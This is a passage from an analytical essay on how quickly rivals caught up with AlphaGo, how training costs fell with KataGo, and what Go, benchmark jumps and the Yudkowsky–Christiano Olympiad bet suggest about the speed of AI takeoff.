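Liu told Synced that Fine Art's architecture "more or less follows" the one in the *Nature* paper. He gave no hardware figures, but said the version running on many machines used fewer resources than DeepMind had reported using, and a centralised version was nearly as good.

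The paper described only AlphaGo Fan, though. DeepMind didn't publish the changes that produced AlphaGo Lee until October 2017, by which time Fine Art had probably been at AlphaGo Lee's level for at least eight months. Tencent must have found its own improvements, and Liu mentioned new ways of generating better self-play games. DeepMind took five months to go from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee Sedol. Tencent took three to six months to go from its first win over a professional to roughly AlphaGo Lee's level.

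DeepZenGo, a version of Zen with deep neural networks, came close to AlphaGo with much less hardware. *World Go Championship 2017* names Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato as its developers. In March 2016, a week after the Seoul match, Zen beat the 9-dan professional Kobayashi Koichi with a three-stone handicap. In November, DeepZenGo lost 2–1 without a handicap to Cho Chikun, widely considered the world's best player in the 1980s. computer-go.info lists its hardware as 44 processor cores and four graphics cards, which fit in one server. The Nihon Ki-in, Japan's Go association, credited its strength to deep learning, the same kind of system AlphaGo used, in *The second Go Denou-sen match, Cho Chihun vs DeepZenGo* (2016).

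DeepZenGo then seems to have stalled near the top professional level. In March 2017 it lost to Fine Art in the UEC Cup final, then lost to Park Junghwan and Mi Yuting and beat Iyama Yuta in a tournament with three-hour time limits. A year later it played Mi again, in the first of three games to mark its retirement. macelee describes the game in *DeepZenGo to retire?* as typical of DeepZenGo, which built up a huge lead in the opening and then lost it with poor play at the end. The published design was enough for a tiny team to reach professional strength within a year, but apparently not to go well beyond it.

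### Catching up with Master and Zero

While Tencent was catching up with AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind was building a much stronger program, AlphaGo Master, which won all 60 of its online games around the start of 2017. A program with a 90% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than once in 500 attempts, so Tencent's Fine Art was still clearly weaker six weeks later.

The gap between Master and Fine Art is hard to measure in Elo points. Master's 60 wins support a lead of at least 510 points over the professionals it played, compared with 380 for Fine Art, which makes the gap at least 130. If the best human was at 3,600 and DeepMind's rating for Master is right, the gap was nearly 880. Master would have won 68% of games against Fine Art with a 130-point lead and over 99% with an 880-point lead. Tencent took less than a year to match a version of AlphaGo that had played in public,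 but by then DeepMind had a newer, stronger version.

Facebook was the next follower with strong public results. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, say their group began trying to reproduce AlphaGo Zero early that year. By 2 May it had released a program that had won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. The later paper, *ELF OpenGo*, gives the final score as 20–0. The program had 50 seconds per move on a single GPU, while the professionals had unlimited time.

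Winning 20 games in a row supports a lead of at least about 315 Elo points. That is well above AlphaGo Lee's, but it doesn't show that ELF OpenGo had caught up with Master. It doesn't even show that it was stronger than Fine Art had been a year earlier, since a program that wins 90% of its games would win 20 in a row about one time in eight. (The slower games were a harder test than Fine Art's online ones, however.)

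Facebook's team also trained a second, reproducible version, which took nine days on 2,000 GPUs to become superhuman. In February 2019, 16 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, they published this work and described the version as "arguably comparable" to the smaller AlphaGo Zero, which trained for three days. The version that beat the professionals was about 150 points weaker but came only six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper.

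| AlphaGo version | Follower at roughly the same level | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---:|
| Fan, October 2015 | Fine Art, August to November 2016 | 10–13 months |
| Lee, March 2016 | Fine Art, November 2016 to February 2017 | 8–11 months |
| Master, January 2017 | Perhaps ELF OpenGo, April 2018 | about 15 months, very uncertain |
| Zero (three-day version), October 2017 | ELF OpenGo, April 2018 to February 2019 | 6–16 months |

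The last two rows are much weaker evidence than the first two. Fine Art may have reached Master's level during 2017 without producing evidence as clear as a 60–0 record. ELF OpenGo, however, may have fallen short of that level, because the three-day AlphaGo Zero was about 500 points below Master in the forum table of ratings. The lag behind AlphaGo Zero is also counted from publication, which came some time after DeepMind finished the program. DeepMind never released its networks, so nobody else can test their strength by playing against them.

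ELF OpenGo helps test Yudkowsky's suggestion that other groups lacked the chips or the expertise to build AlphaGo Zero. Facebook used ordinary GPUs, and seven people wrote the paper. They had to work out some settings that DeepMind hadn't specified, such as the constant that controls how much the search explores. They also changed the code while the first version was training, so they couldn't reproduce that version. None of this delayed them for long. They did need a very large number of chips, and Facebook (2019) expected that most researchers would be unable to repeat the work even with the code.

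Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero led by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, got around the shortage of chips by using volunteers' GPUs (*Mobile Networks for Computer Go*, 2020). In April 2018 it was the strongest public Go program, but Facebook's ELF OpenGo beat it 980–18, a gap of about 700 Elo points. Leela Zero's later networks overtook ELF OpenGo's, partly because the volunteers could train on data that Facebook's networks had generated. Tencent also published a program, PhoenixGo, with a trained network (*Learning to Play*, 2026). Once one follower had released a superhuman program, the others no longer depended on DeepMind.

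### KataGo and the cost of training

KataGo greatly reduced the computation needed for this kind of training. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019) reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. That is 1.4 GPU-years of computation, about one-fiftieth of the 74 used for ELF OpenGo. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo started from random play and used no human games. In three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo on equal hardware, it won 60% to 64% of games.

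Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, achieved much of the reduction in computation by extracting more information from each game. A self-play program needs many games to learn to predict the winner, because each game has only one result. Learning to choose better moves requires deep searches, which increase the computation per game. KataGo searched deeply on a quarter of its turns and briefly on the rest, so it could play more games with the same computation.

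KataGo also learned to predict the final score and which player would end up owning each point on the board. The final ownership of each point shows directly which part of the position the program misjudged, which would be hard to infer from a loss alone.

Wu measured these changes by removing them one at a time from shorter training runs:

| Change | Speed-up in training |
|---|---:|
| Mixing deep and brief searches | 1.37 |
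| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then discarding the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 |
| Letting the network use information from the whole board at once | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 |
| Inputs and rules specific to Go | 1.55 |

Multiplied together, the six changes come to a factor of about 9. The first four don't depend on the rules of Go and account for a factor of 3.6, while the last two account for 2.6. The total is five or six times smaller than the headline figure of 50. Wu suspects that the short runs understated some of the gains and that differences in engineering explain part of the rest. He didn't have the resources to rerun ELF OpenGo's training for a proper comparison. He estimates a saving of about ten times over Leela Zero, which had taken years to train, but this figure is also rough because some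 of Leela Zero's data had disappeared.

KataGo's 19-day run used 1.4 GPU-years, or about 12,300 GPU-hours, which would have cost about $37,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. AI Impacts estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost around $10 million, though that figure included trial runs and was for a stronger program. KataGo's training continued after it matched ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues report that its networks had received over 15,000 GPU-days of training by 2022, about 30 times as much as the 19-day run. Its developers used the efficiency gains to build a better program, as a leading company presumably would.

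The price of reproducing AlphaGo has kept falling. In 2026 Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who used to work at Google, rebuilt it during a sabbatical. He said that, thanks to language models that write code, a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what once took DeepMind a team and millions of dollars. He was working ten years after the original, with KataGo's code freely available. The low price of repeating an old result is weak evidence of how long the original lead lasted, but it shows that the need for a large computing budget keeps others from reaching a particular level of ability only for a while.

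### What if DeepMind had kept quiet?

Other Go programs caught up quickly partly because DeepMind published its methods. Its January 2016 paper described the value network, which other programs lacked. In August 2016, a version of Zen with no value network and no GPU lost to the professional Chou Chun-Hsun despite receiving a two-stone handicap. In July 2017, Zen beat him twice without a handicap. Nearly every strong program of the period drew on the papers DeepMind published in *Nature* over two years.

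On the old trend, Go programs would have reached Lee Sedol's level about five years after AlphaGo, which gives a rough upper limit on how long secrecy could have preserved the lead. With the paper to copy from, Tencent needed less than a year. A project that kept its method secret but played in public would probably have had a lead between the two. Rivals would have known that the goal was reachable, and the makers of Zen and Facebook's darkforest were already using neural networks, as AlphaGo did, before the paper came out. A project that also hid its results would have given rivals less reason to hurry.

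The comparison is harder still because Go was worth little money, so few companies tried to catch up. Tencent was unusual in owning one of China's largest online Go services, where it could use a strong program immediately and test it against professionals. A more valuable technology would attract more competitors and larger budgets, which should shorten the lead. It would also give the leader a much stronger reason not to publish.

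General AI models are a more valuable prize than Go programs, and the gap between them is currently shorter than DeepMind's lead was. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. But this is also a gap between models that outsiders can use, either by downloading them or by paying for access, so rivals can at least study what they do. The estimate leaves out any stronger model that a company is keeping to itself. DeepMind kept the Fan Hui result secret for nearly four months, and a comparison of public Go programs during that time would have shown Crazy Stone and Zen in front.

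By Bostrom's reasoning, whether a lead is decisive depends on how long the takeoff lasts, so even an accurate figure for the lead in months wouldn't settle the question. DeepMind's 8 to 11 months would be more than enough in a takeoff that lasted weeks, but would matter little in one that lasted ten years.

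## Does a jump in one game tell us about general AI?

Yudkowsky used AlphaGo as evidence about how general AI will arrive, though he never claimed that AlphaGo was itself a general AI. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely Go resembles the work a general AI would do. Go is about as well suited as a problem can be to a program that learns by practice.

### What made Go suitable

Zvi, a commenter on Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero post, thought Go was very hard because a game lasts about two hundred moves and a slight change in one stone's position can turn a living group into a dead one. But Zvi also found it oddly easy, because a program can list every legal move, nothing is hidden or random, and the only goal is to win.

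Go's exact rules let a computer simulate the game perfectly, as fast as its chips allow. The program can also play itself, which always gives it an opponent of its own strength, and a computer can score every game without human judgment. DeepMind could therefore give the program more practice by buying more computing power. In most other work, learning depends on something slower, such as a laboratory experiment or a customer's reaction, which more chips don't speed up.

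| | Go | Formal mathematics | Programming with automatic tests | Most paid work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | Yes, once someone has put the problem in formal language | For the code, but often not for what the user wants | No |
| Perfect simulator | Yes | Yes | For self-contained programs | No |
| Unlimited self-play | Yes | No opponent, so it needs a supply of problems | The same | No |
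| Clear signal of success | Yes | Yes | Only as good as the tests | Rarely, or late |

Formal mathematics comes closest to Go. Its proofs are written in a language strict enough for a computer to check each step, so the result is as clear as the score of a Go game. But a Go program that trains against itself has an opponent that improves as it does, whereas a theorem-proving program needs a person or another program to keep supplying problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. In programming, tests are a less reliable check because a wrong program can pass them.

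Another of Yudkowsky's readers thought that general knowledge was different in kind from knowledge of Go. Everything a Go player needs follows from the board and the rules, but a general AI would have to learn most of what it knows from people. Someone who has never been to China, for example, can't work out facts about it if they ignore everything they have heard or read.

### How far the method spread

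Zvi also wondered why DeepMind hadn't tried chess. A reader called gjm doubted that the method would suit it. He suspected that a chess program would do best with no neural network, since a simple count of the pieces already works fairly well and a program gains more from searching quickly than from running a slow network.

Within two months, DeepMind published AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. After a day of training, it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. gjm then estimated that AlphaZero's chips had about 5,000 times as much raw processing power as Stockfish's. If each doubling of speed added 20 Elo points, that much power would have added about 240 points to Stockfish's rating, giving it an expected score of 80% against the original, slightly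 more than AlphaZero had scored.

This comparison is generous to Stockfish, which couldn't have run on AlphaZero's specialised chips. But it also shows that AlphaZero's lead in chess was under 240 points, while AlphaGo Fan had been 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. So the jump was smaller in chess, as Christiano's investment argument predicts. (Strong chess programs also draw many of their games, which makes any lead look smaller in Elo.)

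DeepMind's next version, MuZero, learned its own model of what would follow each action, instead of being given the rules, and used that model to search ahead. This let DeepMind use one method for board games and Atari video games. But MuZero still needed an enormous amount of practice. In a November 2021 discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky cite a figure of 20 billion frames for its full Atari training. At 60 frames a second, that is more than ten years of non-stop play, which a simulator can supply but a physical robot can't.

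EfficientZero, which other researchers published in 2021, reduced this to about two hours of play per game, though it didn't reach MuZero's best scores. MuZero had trained its model mainly on rewards and results, which are single numbers. EfficientZero also compared the model's prediction of the next situation with the network's output for the real next frame, using hundreds of numbers in each comparison. KataGo's ownership predictions had saved computation in a similar way.

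Google DeepMind applied the method to Olympiad mathematics in 2024. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* introduced AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm to write formal proofs. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of that year's six problems.

AlphaGo's method spread well beyond Go, mostly to problems where a program could practise with few resources and check its own results. The first broadly capable systems were instead language models, which began by learning to predict human text.

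### Benchmarks that jump

EfficientZero also started an argument about what counts as a jump. Its average score after two hours of play was about 2.7 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought that, if true, this might falsify Christiano's view, because DeepMind had worked hard on MuZero and he saw that line of research as the closest to AGI. He wanted to measure the advance by how much more practice the earlier method would have needed to catch up. One estimate was four times as much.

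Christiano replied that a small academic group, not MuZero, had held the record for learning from so little play, and that combining the group's method with MuZero's search was an obvious thing to try. He guessed that efficiency had improved fourfold one year and twofold the next, so another fourfold gain wasn't remarkable. A fourfold gain is one year of progress at the faster rate and two years at the slower, so EfficientZero was at most a year ahead of schedule.

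Yudkowsky then asked why the approach that leads to AGI couldn't be just as neglected as this one. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected far more people to be working on any approach close to transforming the world than were working on language models in 2021. A big commercial application from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view.

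A much larger jump came in 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March. The foundation later reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. Astra got that score with the standard "harness", the software that connects a model to the puzzles. It scored 99.9% the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The difference between Astra's two scores shows the effect of the harness, not AI progress over the summer.

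AI Impacts would probably exclude this case, because a measure that is six months old and began near zero has no earlier trend to break. Percentages also make steady progress look abrupt. If a score is $p$, its log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The log-odds of the score rose from −5.3 in March to −0.8 in July and +0.5 in September, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. On that scale, the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is roughly a straight line. But the line has only three points, and the scale was chosen after seeing the scores. Yudkowsky objected to this kind of smoothing when Christiano measured Go in stones.

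### A broad index that doesn't

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's undated *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the top score rose around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch AI's September 2026 figures show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, so Astra was close to the trend on this index despite its startling score on ARC-AGI-3.

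The index began rising faster in 2024, but the change was modest compared with AlphaGo's jump. At 15 points a year, the index gained about 36 points between April 2024 and September 2026. At the old pace of roughly 8 points a year, that gain would have taken four and a half years instead of about two and a half. General models are therefore two years ahead of their earlier trend, while AlphaGo Lee was five or six years ahead of the trend in Go. A jump of AlphaGo Lee's size would now add 75 to 90 points to the index, about twice the entire rise since GPT-4.

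Hanson's averaging argument predicts this pattern, in which narrow measures jump while broad ones rise steadily. The pattern is evidence for his argument even though averaging itself smooths out some of the jumps. If innovations in AI usually improved everything at once, the benchmarks would jump together, and so would the index.

A large jump in an important ability can still barely change an average. In a plain average of forty tests, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% on one of them adds about 1.6 points. The average rises by the same amount whether that test measures puzzle-solving or the ability to design better AI, though a sudden gain in AI research could change the pace of progress in every other area. An index also can't include an ability that nobody has written a test for.

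Yudkowsky made a related point in the 2021 discussion by imagining an investor who wants faster runners. For most of human history, this investor would have put money into cheetahs and ignored people, because building something faster than a cheetah takes a great deal of accumulated intelligence. Measurements of running speed would not have shown that people would eventually do it. Christiano objected that people are also good at breeding animals, so a sensible cheetah breeder would have found a use for intelligence much earlier. He thought the question for AI was whether systems short of AGI would help people build better products. If they do, their growing ability should appear in many ordinary measures before it becomes overwhelming.

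### The Olympiad bet

Christiano repeatedly offered to bet with Yudkowsky on anything to do with AI, but they had trouble finding a disagreement that could be resolved soon enough. Christiano's forecast of a slow takeoff, for example, could take decades to test. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual two-day contest in which school students get four and a half hours each day to solve three hard problems.

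Yudkowsky reasoned partly from AlphaGo. He suspected that automated theorem proving still needed an equivalent of the neural-network-guided search that had made AlphaGo possible, and that more investment alone wouldn't be enough. He said he wouldn't be surprised by a series of shocking headlines in 2023 and a win at the Olympiad in 2024.

In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win IMO gold by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave under 4%. Christiano then looked at past problems and medal thresholds and raised his figure. His final version, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in February 2022, gives 8% for gold and keeps 4% for solving the hardest problem. He treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky gave no number for the hardest problem. They staked credibility but no money.

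Christiano later set out detailed rules in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The developers had to finish the AI before the contest, and it had to keep to the students' time limits. It could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but it had to solve enough problems completely to earn gold without partial credit. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. It remained somewhat unclear whether the deadline was the July 2025 contest or the end of that year.

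In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 out of 42 points, exactly the gold threshold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced DeepMind's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and the IMO's president confirmed it. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. According to a comment under the bet, the prediction market resolved to "yes" after Christiano confirmed the outcome.

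The mathematician Terence Tao urged caution about such results. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes him saying that a student who might not win bronze could reliably win gold with more time, or with a team leader who picks the best of several answers. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company hadn't disclosed beforehand. DeepMind also gave its model good solutions to other problems and some general hints. These are reasons not to compare the models too closely with students, but Christiano's rules didn't forbid such help.

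### How far the result should move a reader

On the final odds, a gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's:

$$\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2.$$

Christiano called this one "bit" of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds. A reader who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky a weight of 67%, and one who had given him 20% would move to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. The first forecasts, of 16% and 4%, would shift the odds towards Yudkowsky by a factor of four instead of two, but Christiano had dropped the 4% within a week, although there had been no new progress in AI.

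Even a factor of two may be too much. One commenter suggested 1.05, since neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had studied the question carefully. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, rather than their models of AI.

Another commenter did better than both of them by giving a gold medal a 30% chance in advance. That forecast beat Yudkowsky's by almost as much as Yudkowsky's beat Christiano's. A third commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have gone above 16%. Yudkowsky did better than Christiano but still thought a gold medal was unlikely, as he had thought AlphaGo's victory was.

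Christiano had also said he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a "hard" (very fast) takeoff from 30% to about 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. These changes would multiply the odds by about 2.3 and 2, respectively. But he said the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. The bet was therefore a better test of how soon AI would become powerful than of whether it would do so in a jump.

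The details of the 2025 contest don't look much like a jump either. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is brutal. The models solved five problems, rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. Neither model found even the correct answer to the sixth, which was rated 50. DeepMind's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI considered reliability the main advance, since each model wrote five flawless proofs with only one submission per problem.

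The contest was also unusually easy. Only one other year since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. In 2022, Christiano had warned that an AI with four attempts had a good chance of meeting an easy year. The sixth problem was the hardest by the rule he had set, so his more confident forecast held up in 2025.

Progress had still been fast. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) noted that the best general language models could solve two of the six problems on that year's US olympiad. In the comment setting out his rules, Christiano said public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had underestimated a steep trend, and, as in Go, a pass-or-fail threshold made the progress look more sudden than it was.

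### From AlphaGo to general models

Yudkowsky has kept using AlphaGo as an example. In the 2021 exchange that led to the bet, he described a type of person who accepts Hanson's arguments in 2008 and is then caught "flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Christiano answered that AlphaGo hadn't surprised him and that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. He wanted forecasts, because otherwise both of them would keep finding support for their views in hindsight.

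*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this part of the debate as an exchange of analogies. Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, and Christiano responds with ships, computers, chess programs and the world economy. Both lists contain real cases, so adding another example to either does little to settle which list AI belongs on. The essay reports that Christiano, though a gradualist, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

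By 2025, AlphaGo also served as a contrast to more general systems. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the Olympiad model, said that researchers had typically spent years building a system for one narrow domain, such as Go or poker, that could do little else. He said OpenAI's model was instead a general language model that used new general-purpose techniques. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement in which Brown's colleague Alexander Wei made the same claim. Google's two systems also show the change. Willison points out that the 2024 version needed people to translate the problems into formal language and took up to three days on some of them, while in 2025 a single model finished within the students' time limit.

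Hanson's argument assumes that innovations rarely bring large gains to many tasks at once. Two months after the mathematics Olympiad, Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, reported a similar result in programming and said that it built directly on the work in mathematics. If one set of techniques can improve results in two fields within months, the gains are correlated, and averaging over more fields smooths out jumps less than it would if the gains were independent.

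Mathematics and programming are a small and favourable sample, however, since both have many of the features that suited Go. The Olympiad task was somewhat less like Go, because the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check with certainty. Wei said that this had required going beyond training on clear-cut rewards. But expert graders agree closely on what makes a proof valid, and they have no such agreement on what makes a good business plan or government policy. Success at the Olympiad is therefore weaker evidence of how quickly AI will improve at that kind of work.
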